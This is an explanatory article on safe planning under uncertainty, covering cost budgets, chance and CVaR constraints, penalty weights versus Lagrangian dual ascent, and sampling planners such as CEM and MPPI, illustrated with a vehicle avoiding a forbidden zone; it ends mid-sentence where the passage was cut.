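# Planning over continuous actions under safety constraints

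## What does it mean to plan within safety bounds?

Planning, in robotics and artificial intelligence, means choosing actions by predicting their effects. A driverless car plans when it compares paths round a parked lorry before turning the wheel. A controller in a chemical plant plans when it uses a model of the reaction to compute the next hour's valve settings. In both cases the actions are continuous, because a steering angle or a flow rate can take any value in a range. The planner must also avoid some outcomes, however much time or money they would save. This requirement has at least four mathematical interpretations in common use, and a plan can satisfy one while violating the other three.

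### A vehicle, a goal and a forbidden zone

A vehicle might have to cross a field to a goal on the far side without entering a forbidden zone, such as a pit, in between. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulate nearly this problem in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, on a field of 10 by 10 units. At each of 15 time steps, the vehicle picks a speed between 0 and 3 and any heading, and random noise disturbs both the heading and the vehicle's resulting position. In one layout, a narrow slit runs through the forbidden zone, so the vehicle can go through the slit or take the longer way around.

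The *state* is whatever about the present bears on what happens next. In this simulation it is just the position; for a heavy car it would include speed and heading, because the car cannot change them at once. The *action* is the pair of numbers the vehicle picks. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the random disturbance at step $t$. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, use this form for drones, robot arms and ground vehicles alike. The *reward* scores each step: the vehicle might earn a bonus at the goal and lose a little for every unit of speed. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the *horizon* is the number of future steps that a plan covers.

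Because of the noise, a 15-step plan is out of date after one step, so many planners replan after every step. The planner optimises a sequence of actions over the horizon, the vehicle carries out only the first, and the planner starts again from the vehicle's actual position. Control engineers call this model predictive control (MPC).

*Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems* (Jamgochian, 2024) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop planning. An open-loop planner fixes one sequence of actions for all possible disturbances, while a closed-loop planner computes a conditional plan, a tree with a separate action for each thing the vehicle might observe along the way. At the slit, an open-loop plan has to leave room for several steps of accumulated noise because it does not include later corrections, so the planner may reject a passage that the vehicle could steer through. The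 conditional plan includes those corrections, but the tree grows very fast with the horizon.

Replanning can also fail when the current plan avoids the zone at every step of the horizon, because the vehicle may have no safe plan one step later. This can happen to a heavy car that needs five steps to brake if its planner looks only three steps ahead. Such a planner lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a feasible plan now guarantees a feasible plan at the next step.

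### Why not try every action?

When each action is two continuous numbers, such as a speed and a heading, there are infinitely many actions and a planner cannot list them all. A grid of ten speeds and 36 headings reduces them to 360, but a 15-step plan still has $360^{15}$ possible sequences, about $2 \times 10^{38}$. Jamgochian describes two sources of growth. The "curse of dimensionality" comes from large spaces of actions and observations, and the "curse of history" comes from possible futures multiplying as the plan gets longer.

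Dynamic programming avoids listing action sequences by working backwards from the last step and storing the best action for each state, which requires a finite number of states. Schmid and colleagues use this method. They draw 50 actions at random and divide the field into cells 0.2 units wide and the driving effort spent so far into 225 levels, which gives 50 × 50 × 225 states, or 562,500. Solving for one fixed trade-off between safety and effort took 80 to 110 seconds on a fast desktop computer. That is manageable for a vehicle modelled as a point on a plane, but adding its speed and heading to the state, at 50 cells each, would raise the count above 1.4 billion. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, not counting its surroundings.

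A coarser grid takes less computation but loses details that safety depends on. If headings are 10 degrees apart, moves of 3 units along neighbouring headings end about half a unit apart, so a narrower slit can fall between them. A coarse cell may also contain both safe ground and the edge of the pit. Schmid and colleagues show that the true probability of staying safe can fall below the computed one by at most an amount proportional to the cell width and to the number of steps. Halving this bound for a given number of steps requires halving the cell width, which multiplies the number of cells by 4 for a two-dimensional position and by 64 for a six-dimensional state.

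### A budget for expected cost

The standard model of decisions under randomness is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a distribution over starting states, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* MDP adds a second number per step, the cost $c$, and a budget $d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven ways of writing the safety constraint and count this one among the most popular:

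$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the last step of a run, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight when it is below 1 (the examples that follow use $\gamma = 1$). In a constrained MDP, "cost" measures unsafe events, whereas control engineers often use the word for whatever they minimise, such as fuel. For the vehicle, $c$ is 1 for every step inside the zone and 0 otherwise.

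The formula is popular largely because it is convenient. Cost adds up along a run just as reward does, so the methods for one work for the other, and a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on each unit of cost, can combine the two into a single sum. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the problem becomes a linear program when the states are finite and the transition probabilities are known.

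But the expectation averages over runs, so an optimal policy can sometimes take a route whose expected cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the slit has an expected cost of 0.2, the way round has an expected cost of 0, and the budget is 0.1. If the slit earns more reward, the best policy that chooses between the two routes picks each with probability 0.5. This policy meets the budget on average, even though the expected cost is twice the budget whenever it picks the slit.

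*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a starker example. In a toy problem, an agent receives one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right. Under a limit $c$ on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step. With a limit of 5, this probability is 5/6 and damage averages 5, but one run in six has no damage and about 13% of runs exceed 10. If the limit must instead hold with probability one, the optimal policy incurs exactly 5 units of damage in every run.

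### When the vehicle cannot see where it is

So far the vehicle has known its position exactly. Real sensors leave doubt, and the partially observable version of the model (a POMDP) takes account of it. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given what has happened. The agent then keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution $b$ over states, and updates it after each action $a$ and observation $o$ by Bayes' rule:

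$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \sum_s P(o \mid s,a,s')\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The constrained POMDP keeps the earlier formula and puts beliefs in place of states. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, write it with an endless run and possibly several costs $C_k$, each with its own budget $\hat c_k$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(b_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, b_0\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_k(b_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, b_0\Big] \le \hat c_k \;\text{ for every } k.$$

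The expectation now runs over the agent's uncertainty about the present as well as over future noise.

One of their test problems shows what this changes. An agent on a line wants to stop near 0. It starts in the dark, with its belief about its position centred on 2, and it can find out where it is by moving towards a light at position 10. Beyond position 12 there is a cliff, where each step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1. A single move of 10 would be the quickest way to the light, but it would centre the belief on the cliff's edge, with half of the probability beyond it, and so break the budget. A move of 5 is better because it brings the agent nearer the light without overshooting. With a clearer reading, the agent can then head for the goal.

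### Constraints on single runs

The remaining three constraints look past the average. Write $U$ for the forbidden zone and $C$ for the total cost of a run.

A *pointwise constraint* must hold at every step of every run:

$$P_\pi(s_t \notin U) = 1 \quad \text{for all } t.$$

A safety constraint that applies at every step allows no budget for violations, however good the other runs are. Wachi and colleagues relate this kind of constraint to the control barrier functions of control theory, which keep a system inside a safe set at each step.

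A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run violates the condition at all:

$$P_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

The words "for some $t$" make the limit apply to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues instead define a probabilistic constraint separately for each time step, and a 1% limit per step is much weaker than a 1% limit per run. If each of 15 steps carried an independent 1% risk, 14% of runs would fail. Lu and Yi apply the chance constraint to total cost, requiring that $C$ stay below a threshold $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Either whole-run constraint is harder to compute than a cost budget, because whether a run has failed depends on its whole history. The usual solution is to add to the state a marker for "has already entered the zone" or a record of the budget left.

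A *CVaR constraint* limits the conditional value at risk, the average cost over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big] \Big\} \le d.$$

CVaR equals the expectation when $\alpha$ is 100% and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks. It is one of many risk measures, which summarise a distribution of outcomes as a single number with a chosen degree of caution. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different risk measure for the same reason, namely that a planner that optimises the expectation does not account for how widely the totals vary from run to run.

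### One route under all four

Suppose the vehicle's route passes close to the zone. In 95% of runs, the vehicle stays outside. In the other 5%, noise pushes it into the zone for two steps, which incurs a cost of 2.

The expected cost is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the route meets a budget of 0.1. It fails a 1% chance constraint because 5% of runs enter the zone. Its CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is 2, so it fails any CVaR limit below 2. It also fails the pointwise constraint, which even one entry in a million runs would violate.

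Two other routes with the same expected cost of 0.1 separate the constraints further.

| Route | Chance of entering the zone | CVaR, worst 5% of runs | CVaR, worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step inside, in 10% of runs | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps inside, in 5% of runs | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 steps inside, in 1% of runs | 1% | 2 | 10 |

The cost budget does not distinguish between the three routes. The 1% chance constraint limits how often failures occur, regardless of their severity, so it allows only the third route, which has by far the worst accidents. CVaR accounts for severity, but computing it over the worst 5% of runs does not separate the second route from the third, while computing it over the worst 1% clearly does. A designer who uses CVaR therefore still has to choose what fraction of the worst runs to include.

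The probability of entering the zone can never exceed the expected number of steps inside it, so a budget of 0.01 on those steps guarantees a 1% chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues cite earlier work that used this inequality to replace the harder chance-constrained problem with the easier budgeted one. The replacement is conservative because it rules out some plans that meet the chance constraint. The ten-step route, for example, meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of steps in the zone is ten times the substitute budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. They extend their method to cover collision probability over a whole run because, they argue, many robot requirements naturally take that form.

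Chance constraints can also produce policies that barely attempt the task in some runs, a side effect that Schmid and colleagues set out to remove. They required a 60% probability that the vehicle reaches the goal in time without touching the zone, and minimised driving effort. The standard formulation counts effort in all runs, including failed ones, so a policy can save effort by hardly setting off in the 40% of runs that are allowed to fail. In the layout with the slit, failed runs took 0.68 units of effort on average and successful ones 16.23. When only the effort of successful runs counted, their average fell to 14.31, while the average for failed runs rose to 6.75, mostly because those vehicles had attempted a risky passage and touched the edge. Both policies aim at the same 60%, but the difference between them would matter to most operators.

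### Two meanings of "hard"

The literature uses "hard" in several senses, which hides these differences. Brunke and colleagues reserve the word for constraints that hold at every step. They place budgets on expected cost in the weakest of their three levels of safety, where a method only encourages good behaviour. Jamgochian and colleagues call the same budgets "hard" and "inviolable", because they are contrasting them with penalties that a designer adds to the reward and weights by trial and error. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes hard constraints as those that a method actively enforces during training.

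If a cost is never negative, a budget of exactly zero is equivalent to a pointwise constraint, because the average cost can be zero only if every run has zero cost. The two differ for any larger budget. For each method described as "hard" in its paper, the later sections therefore state whether the term refers to a cost budget or a pointwise constraint.

### Why noise rules out certainty

Most people who say "the vehicle must never enter the zone" would mean the pointwise constraint, but no policy satisfies that constraint in the simulated field.

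The noise there is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 units in each direction. For a vehicle half a unit from a straight edge of the zone, the chance of being pushed that far in one step is about 1 in 1,300. At one unit, it is about 1 in 8 billion. The chance is never zero, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. Parking does not remove the risk, because the noise also moves a vehicle at rest. Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015) note in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* that unbounded disturbances almost surely drive the state out of any bounded set eventually.

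Uncertainty about the vehicle's current position causes the same problem, even without wind. If the vehicle's belief about its position is Gaussian, some of the probability already lies inside the zone, and no action can remove it with certainty.

One response is to assume a bound on the disturbance. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) notes that robust control methods need worst-case limits on the disturbance to guarantee pointwise constraints. In tube-based MPC, one such method described by Brunke and colleagues, the planner predicts an undisturbed path and tightens the constraints around it, while a second controller keeps the real vehicle inside a tube around that path for any disturbance within the bound. If the tube extends 0.3 units on each side, the planner cannot route the vehicle through a gap 0.5 units wide, even if disturbances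 hardly ever push it that far off the path. Paulson and colleagues object to worst-case designs for this reason, and add that engineers often cannot determine the bounds precisely.

Paulson and colleagues' own method treats limits on actions and limits on states differently. The planner chooses the actions, so their limits can hold at every step, whatever the noise. States depend on the noise, so they get a chance constraint, which here applies to each predicted step rather than to the whole run. Paulson and colleagues apply the method to a simulated fermentation plant with 12 state variables. For the vehicle, it would mean a steering limit that always holds and a minimum distance from the pit that holds with, say, 99% probability at each step. Guaranteeing the distance as well would require justifying a bound on the wind, and if the planner has learned its model from data, that bound must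 also cover the model's errors.

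## Can a penalty for unsafe outcomes replace a constraint?

The simplest way to make a planner avoid unsafe outcomes is to charge for them. The designer picks a weight $\lambda$ and has the planner maximise

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

instead of the original reward. This is *scalarisation*, the merging of several quantities into one number. The budget $d$ has disappeared from the problem. With a weight of 20, the planner will send the vehicle through the forbidden zone whenever a shortcut earns more than 20 units of reward per expected step inside, and whether the result stays within the budget depends on what shortcuts the field happens to offer.

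### The multiplier as a price

The link between the weight and the budget is the Lagrangian. Write $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy. Then

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose that an opponent sees the policy and picks the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can push $L$ down without limit. If the policy keeps to the budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $V_r(\pi)$. The best policy against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem:

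$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \max_{\pi:\,V_c(\pi)\le d} V_r(\pi).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ amounts to maximising the scalarised reward. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary dynamic programming can do this. Each unit of cost over the budget lowers $L$ by $\lambda$, and each unit left unspent raises it by $\lambda$.

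For any nonnegative penalty weight, the best value of $L$ is at least as high as the constrained optimum, because the penalty term never lowers the value of a policy within the budget. The lowest of these upper bounds is the value of the dual problem. Its distance from the constrained optimum is the *duality gap*, and *strong duality* means that the gap is zero.

### Three actions and no weight that fits

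Take a single decision with a cost budget of 0.5 and three actions. Stopping has reward 0 and cost 0, going slowly has reward 4 and cost 0.5, and going fast has reward 10 and cost 1. Going slowly is the best single action within the budget.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Score at weight 8 | Score at weight 10 | Score at weight 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
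| Fast | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The slow action scores at least as well as stopping only if $4 - 0.5\lambda \ge 0$, so the weight $\lambda$ can be at most 8. It scores at least as well as the fast action only if $4 - 0.5\lambda \ge 10 - \lambda$, so the weight must be at least 12. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner never chooses the slow action, which has a cost of 0.5. It goes fast when the weight is below 10, at a cost of 1, and stops when the weight is above 10, at a cost of 0.

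A planner that can choose between stopping and going fast by tossing a fair coin gets an average reward of 5, more than the slow action's 4, at an expected cost of exactly 0.5. But half of the runs have a cost of 1. Expected-cost budgets have the same weakness in the even split between the slit and the way round.

The dual value is the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\max(0.5\lambda,\; 4,\; 10-0.5\lambda)$, which is 5, at $\lambda = 10$. The duality gap is therefore zero if the planner may randomise and 1 if it may not. With randomisation, $\lambda = 10$ is also the rate at which expected reward increases with the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.51, the planner can go fast 51% of the time and get an expected reward of 5.1.

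Even the right penalty weight is not enough to enforce the constraint. At a weight of 10, stopping, going fast and every mixture of the two score equally, so a solver may well return "always go fast". For this reason, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, calls the idea that the optimal weight is enough tempting but seriously flawed.

A fixed penalty weight can fail to find the best action even when actions are continuous. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to choose an angle $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees that minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ within a limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, the best angle lies strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty on $\sin x$, however, every weight below 1 gives 90 degrees and every weight above 1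 gives 0. With a limit of 0.5, for example, the best angle is 30 degrees, which no fixed weight produces.

### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

The general explanation comes from the theory of constrained MDPs that Eitan Altman set out in a standard book and in papers such as *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998). It describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state taking each action:

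$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Expected reward is then a weighted sum, $V_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and expected cost has the same form. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable measures fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function over this solid reaches its maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. A cost budget cuts the solid with a plane, and the best remaining point may lie where the plane crosses an edge, which makes it a mixture of two deterministic policies. In the three-action example, the solid is a triangle, and the cut crosses the edge from "stop" to "fast" at its midpoint.

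*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, the agent therefore needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

A randomised policy can be hard to defend. The blog post gives autonomous driving as a case where randomised decisions raise questions of accountability and explainability. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder to compute. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Continuous noise can help if the starting state and the noise are both spread so smoothly that no single state has positive probability. A deterministic policy can then use the state itself as its source of randomness, for example by going through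 a narrow slit from some positions and taking the long way round from others.

### When strong duality holds

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for continuous states and actions, the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy.

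The proof considers the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. The set of occupation measures is convex, so given the best policies for two different budgets, some randomised policy has the average of their occupation measures, and hence the average of their rewards and costs. The curve of best reward against budget therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. No penalty could make the slow action optimal because it lies below such a line.

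Deterministic plans do not average in this way. If one safe path passes to the left of a pit and another to the right, the path halfway between them goes through the pit. The theorem therefore does not rule out a gap for a planner that returns one fixed sequence of actions.

Slater's condition excludes pointwise constraints because they amount to a budget of zero, and non-negative costs can never average less than zero. Uncertainty about the dynamics is another exception. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent knows a transition probability only to within an interval. The duality gap is positive in that example and falls to zero when the interval shrinks to a point.

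Even with a zero gap, an algorithm may never arrive at a good policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. The agent can solve this problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step. No fixed weights on time in the regions reliably produce this policy. If both weights equal the reward for being at the base, every policy scores the same. If one region has a higher weight than the other region and the base, the agent stays there permanently.

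Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep changing the weights while the agent acts, raising a weight when the agent falls short of the requirement and lowering it otherwise. This rule is called dual ascent. In the example with three actions, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after each decision by the cost minus 0.5. The agent goes fast for the first 20 decisions, and then $\lambda$ hovers around 10 while the agent alternates between stopping and going fast. Its long-run averages approach the coin toss's reward of 5 and cost of 0.5. But whenever the updates halt, the agent is left with the policy "always stop" or "always go fast". Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for the whole trajectory, and only while the updates continue.

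### The case for penalties

Any planner that maximises reward can use, without modification, a scalarised reward that combines the reward and the penalty. The penalised problem also still has a solution when the constrained one does not. For example, if a gust pushes a vehicle inside its safety margin, a constrained planner may find no feasible plan. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) turns most constraints into penalties to avoid this, but keeps hard limits on the first action because they reflect what the actuators can physically do.

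An *exact penalty* works better than a fixed penalty on every unit of cost. It penalises only the excess over the limit, in proportion to its size: $\rho\,\max(0,\,V_c(\pi)-d)$. Among the three single actions, going slowly still scores 4 while going fast scores $10 - 0.5\rho$, so the planner chooses the slow action for any weight $\rho$ above 12. If it may randomise, it chooses the fair coin for any weight above 10.

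A penalty may need to be proportional to the violation to enforce a limit exactly. Suppose a vehicle earns 2 units of reward per unit of speed and the speed limit is 1. If the penalty is $\rho$ times the excess speed, any $\rho$ above 2 makes a speed of exactly 1 optimal. If it is $\rho$ times the squared excess, the best speed is $1 + 1/\rho$, which is 1.1 at a weight of 10 and 1.01 at a weight of 100. *Efficient Computation of Feedback Control for Constrained Systems* (2018) shows the same behaviour in a control problem, where the quadratic penalty gives the constrained solution only as its weight goes to infinity.

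The usual condition for an exact penalty is that its weight be at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier (*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, 2025). In MPC, the starting state changes at every step, and so does the multiplier. The weight must therefore exceed the largest multiplier over all feasible starting states. According to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), this bound is generally unknown, so engineers tune the weight. Paulson and colleagues add that computing the bound means solving a non-convex problem. They suggest that it may be easier to find the upper end of the usable range, where the penalty is so large that the solver can no longer detect differences in the original objective.

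The exact penalty also loses some of the convenience of scalarisation, because it depends on how far the expected cost of the whole plan exceeds the limit, and this excess cannot be split into a penalty for each step. A solver that needs a reward for every step therefore cannot use it directly, but a planner that scores complete plans can.

The natural penalty for a pointwise constraint is a fixed deduction for each step in the forbidden zone. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines how large this penalty must be for the penalised solution to be both safe and optimal for the constrained problem. Without noise, a penalty can replace the constraint under simple sufficient conditions. If every plan's reward lies between 0 and 100, every unsafe plan spends at least one step in the zone, and a safe plan exists, then a penalty above 100 per step ranks all safe plans above all unsafe ones and leaves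 the order among the safe plans unchanged. This argument fails with noise because the risk of entering the zone can be arbitrarily small. For example, if a route has a one-in-100,000 chance of spending one step in the zone, a penalty of 1,000 lowers its expected score by only 0.01, and the planner will take that route for any larger gain in reward.

### What the right weight depends on

A weight converts cost into reward, so the right weight depends on the units of both and on the size of the task's rewards. With a weight of 11, the three-action planner stops. If a new customer pays double, the rewards for stopping, going slowly and going fast become 0, 8 and 20. Going fast then scores 9, so the planner goes fast and exceeds the unchanged budget. An exact penalty with a weight of 13 fails in the same way, because going fast then scores 13.5 and going slowly scores 8.

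Ramirez and colleagues add that a penalty weight often has a nonlinear effect on the outcome, and that with several constraints the designer must choose all the weights jointly. They replicate an earlier experiment in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. A bisection search over the penalty weight took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one run.

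The useful penalty weights may also fall outside the values a designer tests. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained an agent to avoid lava, using nine penalty weights from 0 to 1. When the penalty was added directly to the reward, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. A designer who wanted to allow a moderate number of visits would have had to test weights between 0 and 0.01.

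Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a weight can look like routine tuning, while raising a budget visibly relaxes a requirement. They accept penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, and they exempt exact penalties and other classical methods that penalize only violations. The next section covers planners that avoid weights by ranking plans first on safety and then on reward.

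### A controlled comparison

Ramirez and colleagues also compared fixed penalty weights with dual ascent, a constrained method, under matched conditions. The task was binary classification, and the model had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They trained with 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 values as step sizes for dual ascent. The step size sets how fast the weight responds to a violation.

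None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights left the average near 50% (54% at a weight of 1), and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Dual ascent hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. At the target, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight, and each run took about 5% longer than with a fixed weight.

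The result is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a weight. It is weaker evidence that no fixed weight works, since Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find one that does. Dual ascent can fail too. Its plain version does not converge on the angle problem, so they had to damp the updates.

The experiment also involved no planning. Jamgochian and colleagues made a comparison inside a search tree, which is discussed later with the tree-search methods. Time is likely to matter more in tree search. The five step sizes that failed in the classification task were the smallest, and they made the weight grow too slowly to settle before training ended. A planner that must choose its next action within a fraction of a second can make far fewer updates.

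## How do planners that sample action sequences handle constraints?

A planner that must act within a fraction of a second can draw a few thousand action sequences at random, simulate each one in its dynamics model, and build a plan from the better ones. It needs no grid or derivatives, and a graphics processor can run the simulations in parallel. The cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) both work this way. Their basic forms only maximise reward, so the designer has to add the constraints. Methods of adding constraints differ most when safe sequences are rare or when no sequence satisfies every constraint.

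### Keeping the best samples

CEM keeps a Gaussian distribution over whole action sequences, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For a vehicle that picks a speed and a heading at each of 15 steps, a sequence is a list of 30 numbers. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw $K$ sequences $V_1,\dots,V_K$ from the Gaussian.
2. Simulate each sequence in the dynamics model and add up its reward $R_k$.
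3. Keep the $L$ sequences with the highest reward. These are the *elites*, $E$.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k\in E} V_k, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k\in E}(V_k-\mu)(V_k-\mu)^{\top}.$$

After a fixed number of iterations, the planner returns either the final mean or the best sequence it sampled. The vehicle carries out the first action or first few actions, then replans.

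The elite fraction $L/K$ controls how fast the distribution narrows. A very small fraction lets a few lucky samples determine where the search goes next, while a large one keeps mediocre sequences among the elites and slows the search. A larger $K$ covers more of the space, but each extra sample requires simulating the whole horizon.

Narrowing the sampling distribution is useful when the planner solves a problem once, but risky when it replans. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, ran CEM and MPPI on a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track. They report that CEM's covariance shrinks rapidly once it has found a good trajectory, but that the trajectory can become catastrophic within a few time steps as the surroundings change. They tried several simple ways of widening the distribution again, found none that worked in general, and kept the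 covariance fixed.

### Weighting every sample

MPPI also keeps the covariance fixed, but it uses all the samples. It starts from a nominal sequence $U$, usually the previous plan shifted forward by one step, and draws $K$ sequences $V_k = U + \varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is Gaussian noise. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a compact statement of the update. Written with rewards instead of costs, it is

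$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((R_k - R_{\max})/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big((R_j - R_{\max})/\beta\big)}, \qquad U \leftarrow \sum_{k} w_k V_k .$$

Subtracting the best sampled reward $R_{\max}$ leaves the weights unchanged and prevents numerical overflow. The *temperature* $\beta$ determines how much more weight the best samples get. For three sequences with rewards of 10, 9 and 5, the weights are as follows.

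| Rule | Reward 10 | Reward 9 | Reward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, temperature 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MPPI, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| MPPI, temperature 10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| CEM, two elites | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Williams and colleagues warn that if nearly all the weight falls on one sample, the plan oscillates between solutions instead of converging. If the temperature $\beta$ is too high, bad sequences pull the average towards them. The right temperature also depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) therefore adjusts the temperature during operation, using the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread.

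Computing power is the main limit on the number of samples. At 40 plans per second, 1,200 samples of 2.5 seconds each require about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model per second. Williams and colleagues reached this rate on a graphics card and drove more than 1,700 laps. They drew slightly under 1% of the samples around zero action instead of around the old plan, so the planner could recover when a strong disturbance made the old plan useless.

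### Penalising and discarding

Limits on the actions themselves are easy to enforce. Williams and colleagues clamp every sampled action to the actuator's limits before simulating it, so no simulated car steers further than the real one can.

Obstacles are harder to handle because whether a sequence hits one depends on the whole simulated path. Williams and colleagues describe hard constraints for staying on the track, but they implement them as a large one-off penalty for a collision, which is neither a cost budget nor a pointwise constraint. They do this because a car that can no longer avoid a barrier still needs a plan for getting away from it.

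In MPPI at temperature 1, a collision penalty of 20 divides a sequence's weight by about 500 million, so colliding sequences contribute almost nothing to the average as long as at least one sampled sequence is safe. If every sequence collides and receives the same penalty, the penalty cancels out and MPPI weights the sequences by reward alone.

CEM has trouble sooner because it always keeps a fixed number of elites. Suppose it draws 1,000 sequences and keeps 100, but only 30 of the 1,000 are safe. At least 70 elites are then unsafe, however large the penalty. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) explains that when fewer than half of the elites are safe, the new mean shifts towards the unsafe samples, and the next batch contains more of them. A penalty that grows with the time spent in the zone reduces this effect, because CEM then favours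 the unsafe sequences that spend less time there. The fixed penalty in *LS3* (2021), a large negative reward for any violating sequence, does not distinguish between shorter and longer violations.

The 2020 paper drops the unsafe samples before refitting (a later section covers its main contribution, a check against several learned models at once). Robot motion planners had already used plain rejection. Rejection solves the problem of the 70 unsafe elites, but if the batch contains no safe sequence, the planner has no samples to use for refitting.

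### When almost no sample is safe

An empty batch is a realistic prospect because risk accumulates along a sequence. Suppose that each step of a random sequence is safe with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A 30-step sequence is then safe with probability

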